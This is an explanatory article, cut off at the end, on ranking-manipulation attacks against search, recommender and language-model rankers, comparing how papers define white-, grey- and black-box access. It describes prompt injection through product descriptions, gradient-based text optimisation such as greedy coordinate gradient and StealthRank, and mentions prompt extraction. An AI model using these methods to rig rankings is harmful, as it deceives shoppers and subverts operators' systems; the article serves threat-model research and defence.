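# Black-box and white-box ranking-manipulation attacks: how access defines them and what that implies for realistic threat models

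## How a ranked answer is produced and where an attacker can act

A ranking-manipulation attack changes text that a search engine, recommender or language model will read, in order to raise or lower a target item in the order the system returns. The item can be a web page, a product, a house for sale or a news article. A ranker is any model that orders items for a user, including a chatbot that answers with a numbered list of recommendations. Most people who write product descriptions benefit from a high position, so they have a motive to manipulate the ranking. Some of what they do to improve an item's position is ordinary copywriting and some is manipulation, but the line between the two is blurry.

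Researchers classify these attacks by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, a black-box attacker does not, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Many researchers say that only black-box attacks describe a real danger. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), for instance, in *Someone Hid It!*, call a threat that needs full access to the model's parameters unconvincing in real-world applications. Knowing how a ranking system works helps in judging this claim. A modern system usually runs several models in sequence, and they process text in quite different ways.

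### From the index to a shortlist

When somebody asks a shopping site or a chatbot for the best blender, the system searches an index instead of reading every blender listing in existence. The operator builds this index beforehand, storing all the items in a form that allows fast lookup. The index can be enormous. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a changing catalogue of billions of products that must be searched under strict time limits. First-stage retrieval narrows the index to a manageable set of candidates.

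The older way to retrieve items is by keyword. An index maps each word to the items that contain it, and a scoring rule, usually BM25, ranks items by how much their words overlap with the user's query. This works well for brand names and model numbers but badly when buyers and merchants use different words. For example, a listing that uses only the term "smoothie maker" may never appear in a search for "blender".

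Embeddings deal with that problem. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector (768 numbers per product in Shopify's case), and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors, so "smoothie maker" and "blender" end up close together. The operator runs the model over every item in advance and stores the results. When a user query arrives, the model has to run only once more, on the query itself, and the system looks up the stored vectors nearest to it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on systems that retrieve documents before answering, write the step as

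$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where $q$ is the user query, $D_1$ to $D_N$ are the documents, $E$ is the embedding model, $\sigma$ measures how similar two vectors are (often by the cosine of the angle between them) and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ best. It is fast. In *PROSPER* (2026), a paper on first-stage product search, embedding retrieval over 80 million products takes about 10 milliseconds. Eslami, Gaiduk and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Pretrained Dense and Contextual Embeddings*, tested the embedding models of the search company Perplexity on more than 30 million documents, which they had pooled from over a billion web pages. Operators often run several retrievers side by side; Shopify combines keywords, embeddings and a generative model that writes out short codes standing for products.

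The operator computes each blender's vector before the user types a query, and does so without considering any other blender. Text aimed at this stage can only shift that vector within a fixed space, and the shift is the same regardless of rival listings or the user's exact words.

### Rerankers and language models

Operators keep large language models away from this first cut mostly because of cost. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best language model scored 77.6 points out of 100 and the best embedding model 77.2, but one run through the benchmark cost $154 with the language model and $0.11 with the embedding model. So a cheap model builds the shortlist, and an expensive one works only on the shortlist. *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (2026) describes a low-cost pipeline for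 multilingual search with a typical funnel, in which keyword search finds 2,000 candidates, embeddings order them and keep 1,000, and a reranker reorders the top 20. Everything from 21st place down keeps the order that the embeddings gave it, so a blender in 21st place can't gain from a listing written to persuade the reranker.

A reranker is a heavier model that reorders a list which retrieval has already produced. It is usually a cross-encoder, which reads the user query and one listing together as a single passage and outputs one relevance score. This lets it relate every word of the query to every word of the listing, whereas an embedding model processes the two separately. A cross-encoder needs a full pass through the model for each pair, which is manageable for 100 candidates but impractical for 80 million. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites Walmart's search engine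 as a large-scale deployment. A cross-encoder scores each listing on its own, so nothing in one listing can change the score of another.

A listwise ranker takes the whole shortlist at once and is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 15 ways of moving an item up a list, gives the model a user query of the form "I am looking for a ...", followed by a numbered list of up to ten items, each with a name and a description, and asks it to return them all in ranked order. In a commercial system, the ranking prompt consists of the operator's hidden instructions on how to order the items. Because the model receives all the items in one text, an item's position in the input affects its position in the output. *GEO-BENCH* therefore shuffles each list into ten random orders and takes the target item's median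 rank.

This arrangement also gives an attacker a way to act. The target item's description is in the same text as the operator's instructions, so the model may follow a sentence in the description that looks like an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Rerankers that score one pair at a time can be vulnerable too. In earlier work cited by Nimase and colleagues, injected prompts inflated the scores of one such model, monoT5, but did not affect BM25.

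Language models don't always rank listwise. *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), an evaluation of search across languages, tests both listwise rerankers and pointwise ones (one item at a time) built on the same family of language models. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) used a pointwise language model in a live property search between April 7 and May 8, 2026, and users clicked 5.3% more often than with the plain retrieval order. Some systems also do better without a reranker. El Assadi and colleagues found that listwise reranking raised a strong embedding model's score from 22.3 to 35.1 on a benchmark of questions that need reasoning. On a benchmark of more ordinary searches, the same sort of embedding model scored higher alone (63.1) than any reranked combination (60.3). A query like "best blender" looks more like an ordinary search, so an attacker can't assume that a language model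 will order the results.

In a chatbot, the last step is for a language model to write the answer. Tran and colleagues write this as $y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$, where $F$ is the model, $P$ the operator's prompt and $y$ the reply. The model can rank items as it writes. For example, if it processes ten pages about blenders and then writes "1.", the blender it names next is ranked first.

### Where outsiders' text gets in

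Very little of the text in that chain comes from the operator. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists prices and product descriptions from outside providers, as well as "other third-party content", among the things ChatGPT considers when it picks products. ChatGPT also summarises reviews from public websites, which OpenAI does not verify. Merchants can apply to submit their own product feeds, and Shopify merchants' data already comes in through Shopify's catalogue. According to OpenAI, the separate shopping research feature reads retailers' product pages directly and avoids low-quality or spammy sites. So the blender's maker can write the listing and the feed, customers (or people posing as customers) can write the reviews, and anyone with a website can write a page that a search may turn up.

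Editing text cannot change some of the inputs to a ranking. In Shopify's generative retriever, several products can share one code, and search then picks the eligible product with the highest quality score, which combines ratings, popularity, brand prevalence and the shop's sales. ChatGPT takes into account price and the information it has stored about the user, which no seller can see.

### Goal, capability and knowledge

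A threat model states what an attacker wants, can change and knows. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated listings, gives an example. The attacker wants to get one listing into the top few places, and can rewrite that listing or add to it, but cannot change the other candidates, the user query or the ranker. The attacker does not know what defence the platform uses, but may send test inputs (probes) to a ranker while working on the text. The attacker also prefers fluent prose, because shoppers will read the same listing.

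An attacker may want to promote an item or suppress it, and the two goals have different requirements. Promoting a blender means getting it through retrieval and then past its rivals at every later stage, whereas suppressing it only requires keeping it from being retrieved, since a reranker cannot restore an item it never receives. Li and colleagues suppress documents this way by adding a few tokens (words or fragments of words) that push a document's vector away from the cluster of texts on its topic. They think the method is unpromising for lifting a relevant document above other relevant ones. When they reversed it to promote a document unrelated to the user queries, the share of queries for which the document reached the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

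Suppression can also require a different capability. A seller who controls only one listing can lower a rival's rank by outranking it. If a language model processes the whole shortlist at once, the seller can also try text that disparages the rival or tells the model to rank it low. Neither method changes the rival's vector. To move that vector away from the page's topic, someone has to edit the rival's page. Li and colleagues have in mind sites where the public can add or change text, such as Wikipedia or a forum thread open to replies from anyone.

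Write access is the ability to change or add text that the ranker will read. Nearly every attack in the literature assumes some of it, though attacks that tamper with a model's training are a partial exception. Tran and colleagues describe a common version, "insert-only" access, in which the attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot read or delete existing ones. Their summary of threat models files this under the attacker's knowledge, but write access and knowledge are separate. A complete copy of the ranker's weights is useless to an attacker who cannot place text where the ranker will read it, and a shopkeeper can edit their own listing without knowing anything about how the ranker works.

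Access to a ranker's weights lets an attacker compute gradients. A ranker turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights to produce a score or an ordering. A gradient measures how much that result would change if each of the input numbers moved slightly, and it is computed by working backwards through the ranker's calculation. If an attacker can add ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about a million ways to swap one of them. Without gradients the attacker has to try swaps and see what happens, whereas one backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of all million. The estimate is rough because swapping a token changes the input numbers by more than a small amount, so the attacker still has to run the most promising swaps through the model and keep whichever does best.

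### Measuring a change of rank

To compare attacks on lists of different lengths, Nimase and colleagues use normalised rank gain:

$$\text{normalised rank gain} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}$$

Here $r_b$ is the target item's rank before the edit, $r_a$ is its rank after, and $L$ is the number of items in the list. Rank 1 is the best. A blender that moves from 8th to 3rd in a list of ten scores (8 − 3)/9, or about 0.56. A move from last to first scores 1, no movement scores 0, and a fall from 3rd to 8th scores about −0.56, so the score also measures suppression. An item that the ranker leaves out of its answer gets rank $L + 1$, and Nimase and colleagues clip the score so that it never goes below −1.

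Averages of this number look small because an item's starting place limits how much it can gain. The blender in 8th place can gain at most 7/9, and an item already in first place can gain nothing. Nimase and colleagues use every item in a list as a target, so even an attack that always lifted its target to first place would have an average gain of only about 0.5. The formula also counts a move from 10th to 8th as much as a move from 3rd to 1st, although users give almost all their attention to the top few positions. Nimase and colleagues therefore report separately how often an edit moves an item into first place.

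GEO-BENCH provides lists that already include the target item. A gain of 0.56 there applies to a blender that has been retrieved, and doesn't show whether the same edit would have made retrieval more or less likely.

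## What white-box, grey-box and black-box mean for a ranker

Ranking researchers took the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box from work on classifiers. An image classifier reads one image, and the attacker usually controls all of it. A ranker may read the operator's instructions, the shopper's query and rivals' listings as well as the attacker's own listing, and an attacker can know some of these without knowing the others. The three labels don't specify which ones the attacker knows, and researchers have labelled the same attack both white-box and black-box.

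### Definitions from NIST and from ranking research

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by how much the attacker knows in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose for training). Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but studying it shows how a system holds up against the worst possible opponent and gives defences a hard test. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows which defences the operator uses.

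A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model, but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users already have. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

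Read literally, this definition makes nearly every "white-box" attack on a language-model ranker a grey-box attack, because anyone can download an open model's weights but its developers seldom publish all the training data. But when Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box attacks in detail, they require only the architecture and the weights.

The definitions in ranking papers are narrower and inconsistent with each other. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents an attack that swaps words in a document for synonyms, defines an attack as white-box if the attacker has full access to the model and can compute its real gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no information about the model and can only probe it. The paper doesn't define a grey-box class.

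*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack that inserts generated sentences into a document, uses all three classes. Its white-box attacker knows the training data and hyperparameters, much as in the NIST taxonomy, and the paper considers such attacks useful for research but impractical. Its example of grey-box knowledge is user reviews and ratings on sites such as Amazon. This is an odd example for a text ranker, since anyone can read reviews. It makes more sense for a recommender that learns from ratings, because a person reading the ratings sees part of the training data.

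Nimase and colleagues use "white-box" only for attackers who can compute gradients from the ranker's weights. Their black-box attackers can only give the ranker lists of items and observe how it orders them. They add a "white-hat" class, in which a language model rewrites a description in a fixed style without any input from the ranker. "White-hat" describes the kind of edit, or perhaps its motive, rather than a level of access.

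Differences in how papers define "black-box" matter most in practice. Wu and colleagues' black-box attacker probes the ranker, while Nimase and colleagues' may or may not. Li and colleagues use "complete black-box" for an attacker who can't probe at all and knows neither the user query nor the other documents. So a "black-box" attacker may have tested hundreds of drafts on the ranker or may never have seen it.

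Vassilev and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by listing an attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge. The capabilities include probing and control over the material a model reads while answering, which is a form of write access. However, they define white-box and black-box in the part on predictive AI, and the part on generative AI has sections on attackers' goals and capabilities but none on their knowledge. Calling an attack on a chatbot "white-box" therefore stretches a definition written for predictive AI.

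A threat model can easily mix what the attacker knows with what the attacker can do. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three nested levels of access to systems that connect facts from retrieved documents into a graph before answering. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only how the system ranks passages. The middle level adds knowledge of the retriever's gradients, and the highest also lets the attacker inspect the graph and delete facts from it. Deleting facts requires write access, so any additional damage at the highest level can't be credited to knowledge alone. At all three levels the attacker also edits the user's query, which no seller can do.

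### Four axes from image classifiers

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that the attacks made very different assumptions. They sorted the attacks by whether the attacker can probe the target, how detailed the feedback is, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data matches the target's training data. All four criteria apply to ranking, with some adjustment.

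On the probing axis, an attacker either can probe the system or can't. Suya and colleagues' example of one who can't is a malware writer trying to get past a victim's scanner without being able to run it. When attackers can probe, fees, rate limits and the fear of arousing suspicion may restrict how often they do it. A blender seller probes a shop by changing the listing, running a search and checking where the blender ranks. This is clumsier than probing a classifier because every draft is public during the test, and if the shop computes its embeddings in advance, the seller has to wait until it processes the new text.

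An attacker's feedback from a classifier can be just the predicted label, confidence scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label. Feedback from a ranker is explained below.

Data quality refers to how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data. The two might share inputs, labels, both or neither. A ranker's training data typically consists of user queries, documents, and some record of which documents suited which queries, such as clicks or human judgements. A seller can copy thousands of listings from a shop's public pages but can't see what shoppers clicked on, and so has the right inputs without the labels. Bigdeli and colleagues varied this overlap. Their target ranker was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, and they prepared attacks using models trained on that collection and models trained on unrelated public datasets.

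Suya and colleagues classify the quantity of an attacker's data only by whether it is enough to train a useful substitute model. For a ranker, this depends partly on probing, because an attacker can use probes to create the missing labels. Wu and colleagues send the target ranker a collection of user queries, treat the top-ranked results as relevant, and train a substitute on these labels.

Twelve of the 24 combinations in Suya and colleagues' taxonomy had no published attack. These include every case where the attacker has plenty of data but it matches the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this is perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, and the seller with the copied listings is in roughly this situation.

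They treat pretrained models as a side issue. An attacker who downloads one has no data but benefits from the data its developers used. For rankers, pretrained models deserve more prominence, since capable embedding and language models are free to download. Li and colleagues' attacker, for example, needs only the document and downloaded models.

An attacker who has a substitute model may not know how closely it resembles the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this problem when they tried to test large technology companies' classifiers through the official interfaces and realised they didn't know what to train their substitute on. They argue that the terms white-box and black-box leave out many cases in between. They classify attacks by whether the substitute and the target share a data source, an architecture and a class balance (the proportion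 of training examples in each category), which gives eight cases. Except in the white-box case, attackers don't know which of the eight they are in.

The same goes for a seller who prepares text on a downloaded language model that happens to be the one the shop uses. The text works as well as it would if the seller had known, but the seller couldn't have counted on that. Researchers who use the same model as both substitute and target therefore need to specify whether the imagined attacker knows they are the same.

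### Scores, or only the order

Attackers who probe a classifier get back either scores or a decision. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker who sees scores can estimate the model's gradient without its weights, by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the score changes. A decision shows the attacker only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues also report that recent methods can fool classifiers with relatively few probes, typically under 1,000.

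Wu and colleagues apply the distinction to ranking. A score-based attacker sees the relevance score of every candidate, while a decision-based attacker sees only positions, and only for the part of the list that the search engine shows. They use decision-based feedback because real search engines don't publish scores.

Suppose a blender in 8th place has a relevance score of 0.412 and the blender in 7th place has 0.430. The seller of the 8th-place blender changes a word in its description, and its score rises to 0.415. A seller who sees scores learns that the new word helped, but one who sees only the order finds the blender still in 8th place and may well discard the change.

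Tang and colleagues show how much this changes the attacker's calculation, because they pursue one goal with both kinds of information. They want to push certain passages down the list. With rank feedback alone, their attack tries one synonym at a time and keeps a swap only if the observed ranks get worse for those passages. A rank changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. When the attacker has the retriever itself, they replace the rank of passage $i$ with a smooth approximation:

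$$\hat{r}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{(s_i - s_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the similarity scores of two passages. Each term is close to 1 if passage $j$ scores well above passage $i$ and close to 0 if it scores well below, so the sum roughly counts the passages that score above passage $i$. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply a term switches from 0 to 1. A tiny change in any score now changes the total, and the attacker can compute which way to push the scores.

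The order is more informative than a classifier's bare label, though Wu and colleagues liken the two. A seller can watch a blender climb from 8th to 7th to 6th, whereas a label shows no change until it flips. But the seller can only see changes within the visible part of the list, so if a shop shows ten results, a climb from 60th place to 11th goes unseen.

The order a language model returns is also noisy. The attack in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly tests and revises text inserted into a product page. It shuffles the products and averages over two replies before judging each draft. A listwise language model writes out an order and may never compute a separate relevance score for each item, in which case an attacker has no score to obtain.

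More detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a better attack. Suya and colleagues built an attack for classifiers that return only the most likely label and its confidence, and allowed it 100,000 queries. It beat the best existing attack for that setting but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. Since an attacker can always ignore the confidence, this probably reflects how little work had gone into that setting. Published attacks may therefore understate how much a given kind of access helps an attacker.

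### What else the ranker reads

A listwise ranker's output depends on five things:

$$\text{order} = M_\theta(P, q, C, x)$$

Let $M$ be the model, $\theta$ its weights, $P$ the ranking prompt, $q$ the user query, $C$ the competing items and $x$ the text of the target item, which the attacker writes. White-box access usually means knowing $\theta$. But the gradient measures how the output changes with $x$ when everything else is fixed, so the attacker also needs the correct $P$, $q$ and $C$ to compute it. An attacker who guesses these incorrectly gets an exact gradient for a slightly different ranker.

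The information a seller needs besides the model's weights depends on the type of ranker. With an embedding model, the seller can compute a listing's vector exactly from the weights, and needs to guess the user query only to know where to move the vector. Attacking a cross-encoder requires the query but not the rivals' listings. Only an attack on a listwise ranker requires both.

Researchers differ on each of these. Wu et al. and Bigdeli et al. tell the attacker the exact user query. Li et al. object that a real attacker has to edit the document before anybody searches for it. This is fair, but many queries are easy to predict. A blender seller can be sure that people will search for "best blender".

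Anyone can run a search and read the results, so the competing items are partly public. Bigdeli and colleagues use those results to steer their inserted text towards the document that currently ranks first. Attackers usually can't see the rest of the collection.

Most attacks also assume that retrieval has already picked the target item. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested edits to web pages that Anthropic's Claude models use when they recommend hotels or restaurants. They fetched a set of pages once, then gave the model the same pages in the same order every time, changing only one. Apart from the model's own randomness, any change in the ranking therefore came from the edit. But the edited page also couldn't drop out of the results, as it might on the live web.

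The table sets six attacks side by side. "Assumed" in the last column means that the target item is already on the shortlist.

| Attack | Ranker's weights | Probes and feedback | Ranking prompt | User query | Competing items | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks tested by Nimase and colleagues | Used | None | Hidden | Product type known, wording not | Known | Assumed |
| Wu and colleagues | Hidden | Many; positions in a partial list | Not applicable | Known | Top results visible | Assumed |
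| Bigdeli and colleagues | Hidden | Allowed but hardly needed; ranked results | Not applicable | Known | Top result visible | Assumed |
| Pfrommer and colleagues, simulated search | Not used | Repeated; order of products in the reply | The researchers' own; probes run under it | Known | Fixed set of eight products | Assumed |
| Caville and colleagues | Hidden | Up to 20 per trial; the ranked answer | Attacker can't change it; probes run under it | Known | Fixed set of pages | Assumed |
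| Li and colleagues | Hidden | None | Not applicable | Hidden | Hidden | The stage under attack |

Every row except the gradient attacks describes something that at least one paper calls black-box. Caville and colleagues' attacker can try a draft, read the answer and try again, and has almost nothing in common with Li and colleagues' attacker.

### Attacks that strain the labels

Suppose a shop ranks its products with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and keeps its ranking prompt secret. A seller downloads the weights and uses them to compute an attack. Nimase and colleagues call this white-box. In their main tests, they keep the prompt that each gradient attack's developers wrote, reasoning that access to the weights wouldn't reveal the platform's prompt. Under the NIST definition, the attack is grey-box because the seller doesn't have the prompt, which is part of the system.

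Both answers are defensible, but the term "white-box" tends to obscure a practical problem with the missing prompt. The seller optimises text under one prompt and needs it to transfer, meaning it must still work under a different prompt, even though the weights are identical. It seems clearest to let "white-box" refer to access to the weights and to mention the hidden prompt alongside. "Grey-box" can then describe a seller who knows which model the shop uses but doesn't have its weights. The prompt may not stay secret, either. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions) as an attack in its own right.

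Other attacks are no-contact, meaning that the attacker neither probes the target ranker nor optimises the text against any other. In one that Nimase and colleagues call Zero-Shot, the attacker asks a language model once for a persuasive passage and adds it to the product description. They class this as black-box, but they class using a language model to rewrite the description in a more authoritative style as white-hat, although both are no-contact attacks made without any access to the ranker.

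Li and colleagues' attack also never touches the target ranker, but it differs from a no-contact attack because it computes gradients on a downloaded substitute model and relies on the attack transferring to the target. Using gradients makes an attack white-box only if they are the target's own gradients. Vassilev and colleagues also classify this technique as black-box.

The oddest case is the attack by Pfrommer and colleagues, which Li and colleagues list among white-box works, where the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, but Nimase and colleagues list as black-box. The two papers that classify it came out in the same year and share two authors, Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu.

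In the original paper, Pfrommer and colleagues have one language model propose text to insert into a product page, and they score each proposal by the order in which another language model then mentions the products. No step uses the second model's weights. The attack was run on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has never released. It is therefore black-box under every definition above that is based on access to the model's internals.

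The other label may come from Pfrommer and colleagues themselves, who write of a "white-box assumption". They mean the assumption that an attacker can edit the page text exactly as it appears in the model's input, whereas a real search engine might cut up or summarise a page first. This assumption concerns write access and the pipeline around the model, not the model's weights. Li and colleagues don't explain their classification, so it is a guess that they took it from this passage.

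The mistake has some effect on the argument made by Li and colleagues. They claim that most existing attacks are white-box and therefore unconvincing as real threats, and this paper is one of the five they cite in support.

The label "black-box" covers two attackers in Pfrommer and colleagues' work, although the second had far less information about its target. The first, in their simulation, tested drafts on the ranker itself, with a fixed set of eight products and a prompt template that the researchers wrote. Later, they took text prepared on GPT-4 Turbo as a substitute model, put it on web pages and had one of Perplexity's online models read those pages. This second attacker got no feedback from the target while preparing the text.

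### What a statement of access has to include

Caville and colleagues come close to fully stating what their attacker can and can't do. The attacker can edit one page that already mentions the target item, can edit it repeatedly and see the resulting rankings, and may include false claims. The attacker can't see the model's hidden state or how the search works internally, and can't change the user query, the weights, the system prompt or the retrieval. They also state that their study doesn't cover whether the edited page would still be retrieved on the live web.

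Even so, the limit of 20 attempts appears elsewhere in the paper, and the threat model specifies that the attacker can't alter the system prompt but not whether the attacker can read it. The experiment also gives the attacker an advantage a hotel owner wouldn't have, because each attempt competes with the same pages in the same order, while on the live web the other pages might change between attempts. Researchers need to distinguish the access they used to run the experiment from the access they attribute to the attacker.

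A complete statement of the attacker's access first identifies the target model, its stage in the ranking system, and whether the attacker has its weights, knows only its name or knows neither. For the ranking prompt, the user query and the competing items, it specifies whether the attacker knows each exactly, can guess it or has no idea. If the attacker can probe the ranker, the statement gives the number of probes, what the attacker may vary between them, and whether they return scores, a full order or only the top few places. If there is a substitute model, the statement describes how that model resembles the target and whether the attacker knows about the resemblance. It also covers the attacker's knowledge of the operator's defences, as the NIST definition of white-box does. It lists write access separately, including whether the attacker's text reaches the model unaltered.

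For the blender seller, such a statement could read as follows. The seller can rewrite one listing, which the shop passes to the ranker word for word. The seller has the weights of the shop's language model but not its ranking prompt, and knows nothing about the shop's spam filters. The seller knows that people will search for blenders but can only guess their wording. The seller can read the rival listings on the first page of results but has not tested any drafts on the shop's own system. The seller also assumes that retrieval will shortlist the blender.

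## Attacks computed from the ranker's weights

A rank has no useful gradient, even for a seller who has the ranker's weights, and a listwise language model may have no scores to use instead. It does compute a probability for every token it might write next, so Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, worked with the probability that the model's answer opens with the target item. If $P$ is the ranking prompt, $q$ the user query, $C$ the competing items and $x$ the target item's text, their loss is

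$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(x) = -\log p(\text{"1. [target item]"} \mid P, q, C, x)$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to list the target first, and it grows as that becomes less likely. A slightly better text lowers the loss slightly, even if the visible order stays the same. But the loss depends only on first place, so a text that would lift a blender from 9th to 4th without making first place more likely does not lower it.

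### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Kumar and Lakkaraju minimise this loss with greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that came out of research on getting chatbots past their safety training. It starts with a row of placeholder tokens in the target's listing. In each round, it estimates how the loss would change if token $b$ replaced the token now at position $i$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_b - e_{x_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

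Here $e_b$ and $e_{x_i}$ are the model's vectors for the new token and the old one, and $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient at that position. The algorithm shortlists the swaps with the best estimates, runs a few of them through the model to get their true losses, keeps the best and starts again. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) ran a version for comparison that shortlists 256 tokens for each of 30 positions, or 7,680 possible swaps, and fully tests only 20 candidate texts per round.

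Nothing in the rank loss requires readable text, and the algorithm tends to produce a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Later attacks therefore add penalties, and their objectives have the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(x) + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}(x) + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}(x)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}$ is high when a language model finds the text improbable, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$ is high when the text contains openly promotional words, and the $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

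### Three attacks on language-model rankers

Kumar and Lakkaraju use the rank loss alone and call the result a strategic text sequence. They tested it on Meta's Llama-2, with a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and a user who asks for an affordable one. One target, priced at $199, almost never appeared in the model's recommendations but came first after 100 rounds of search. Another, at $89, usually came second but settled in first place within 1,000 rounds.

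These gains depended on the order of the products in the model's input. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the text improved the $199 machine's rank in about 40% of 200 trials and made no difference in most of the others. For the $89 machine, the text worsened the rank about as often as it improved it. Shuffling the list during the search as well fixed most of this, because the search then had to find text that worked for many orders.

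StealthRank uses all three terms, with weights of 50 for rank, 1 for readability and 5 for promotional words. At each position, it stores a score for every token in the vocabulary, which makes the text a blend of many possible texts. Because the blend can change smoothly, the attack can follow the gradient directly instead of testing swaps. Each step adds random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and the noise shrinks over 2,000 steps. At the end, the attack picks the highest-scoring token at each position and inserts the resulting text into the description.

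Tang, Fan and colleagues tested StealthRank on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using Kumar and Lakkaraju's product data and a second set of real retail products, in lists of eight or ten. On the first dataset, StealthRank gave the target an average rank between 1.46 and 2.50, depending on the model. The strategic text sequence did worse, with average ranks between 3.50 and 5.80. The attack by Pfrommer and colleagues, which needs no weights, did about as well as StealthRank on two of the four models and much worse on the other two. It may have been at a disadvantage because the small models struggled with its long instructions.

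The penalty on promotional words does not seem to have worsened the ranking. In a test with coffee machines on Llama-3.1-8B, 62% of the texts that reached first place under the rank loss alone contained words like "top" or "recommend". With all three loss terms, only 6% did, and the average rank was slightly better (1.2 against 1.6). But the texts were fragile. In two examples, changing a word or two took a product from first place to not being mentioned at all.

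Rank Anything First, the attack in Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, drops the blend and writes its text one token at a time from left to right. For each position, it uses the gradient of the rank loss and the readability of each token to shortlist 512 candidates. It then computes both losses exactly for every candidate and draws one at random, favouring those with low losses. The weight on readability changes as it goes:

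$$w_{\text{read}} = \beta \cdot \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. Readability gets a large weight when the model is nearly certain of the next word, as with "steel" after "stainless", and the rank loss gets more weight when many words would fit.

Optimizing for readability helped the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank was 3.69 with both losses and a worse 5.01 with the rank loss alone, which also made the search slow to converge. Xing and colleagues suggest that without the readability loss, the shortlist changes too much from one step to the next. Their attack typically fails in one of two ways. It either produces a fluent continuation of the description that doesn't improve the rank, or gives different products nearly the same phrases,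 which a shop could detect by comparing listings.

Xing and colleagues used the same product data and four models as Tang, Fan and colleagues, and re-ran the two older attacks. The results are hard to reconcile. The table gives the target's average rank across books, cameras and coffee machines, in a list of ten where 1 is best.

| Ranker | Strategic text sequence, StealthRank paper | StealthRank, StealthRank paper | Strategic text sequence, Xing and colleagues | StealthRank, Xing and colleagues | Rank Anything First, Xing and colleagues |
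|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.50 | 1.46 | 6.46 | 6.41 | 3.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.40 | 1.46 | 5.68 | 5.60 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.50 | 2.10 | 6.38 | 5.96 | 3.84 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.80 | 2.50 | 6.42 | 4.67 | 3.91 |

On three of the four models in the later tests, StealthRank does worse than the rank of 5.5 that Xing and colleagues expect without an attack. That baseline is a guess from the middle of the list. Their examples include products in 11th place out of ten, presumably ones the model left out, so the true baseline may be higher. They say the older tests made the attacks look more effective by always putting the target last in the input. But according to the StealthRank paper, the target was last only during the search and was in a random position in the tests, so this can't be the whole explanation.

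Another possible cause is the blend. Xing and colleagues found that StealthRank's loss kept falling while the text it produced got worse, because picking one token per position discards much of what the search found. Its best texts often came early, so the result may depend heavily on when the search is stopped and which text is kept. The two papers share an author, Xiyang Hu, which makes a simple misunderstanding of the method less likely. When Nimase and colleagues re-scored all three attacks under one protocol, the gains were even smaller.

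All three attacks compute the rank loss on the whole input, including the researchers' own ranking prompt, the user query and the rivals' descriptions. None of the papers treats the prompt as secret. The attacker only has to allow for the order of the products.

### Moving a passage towards the queries

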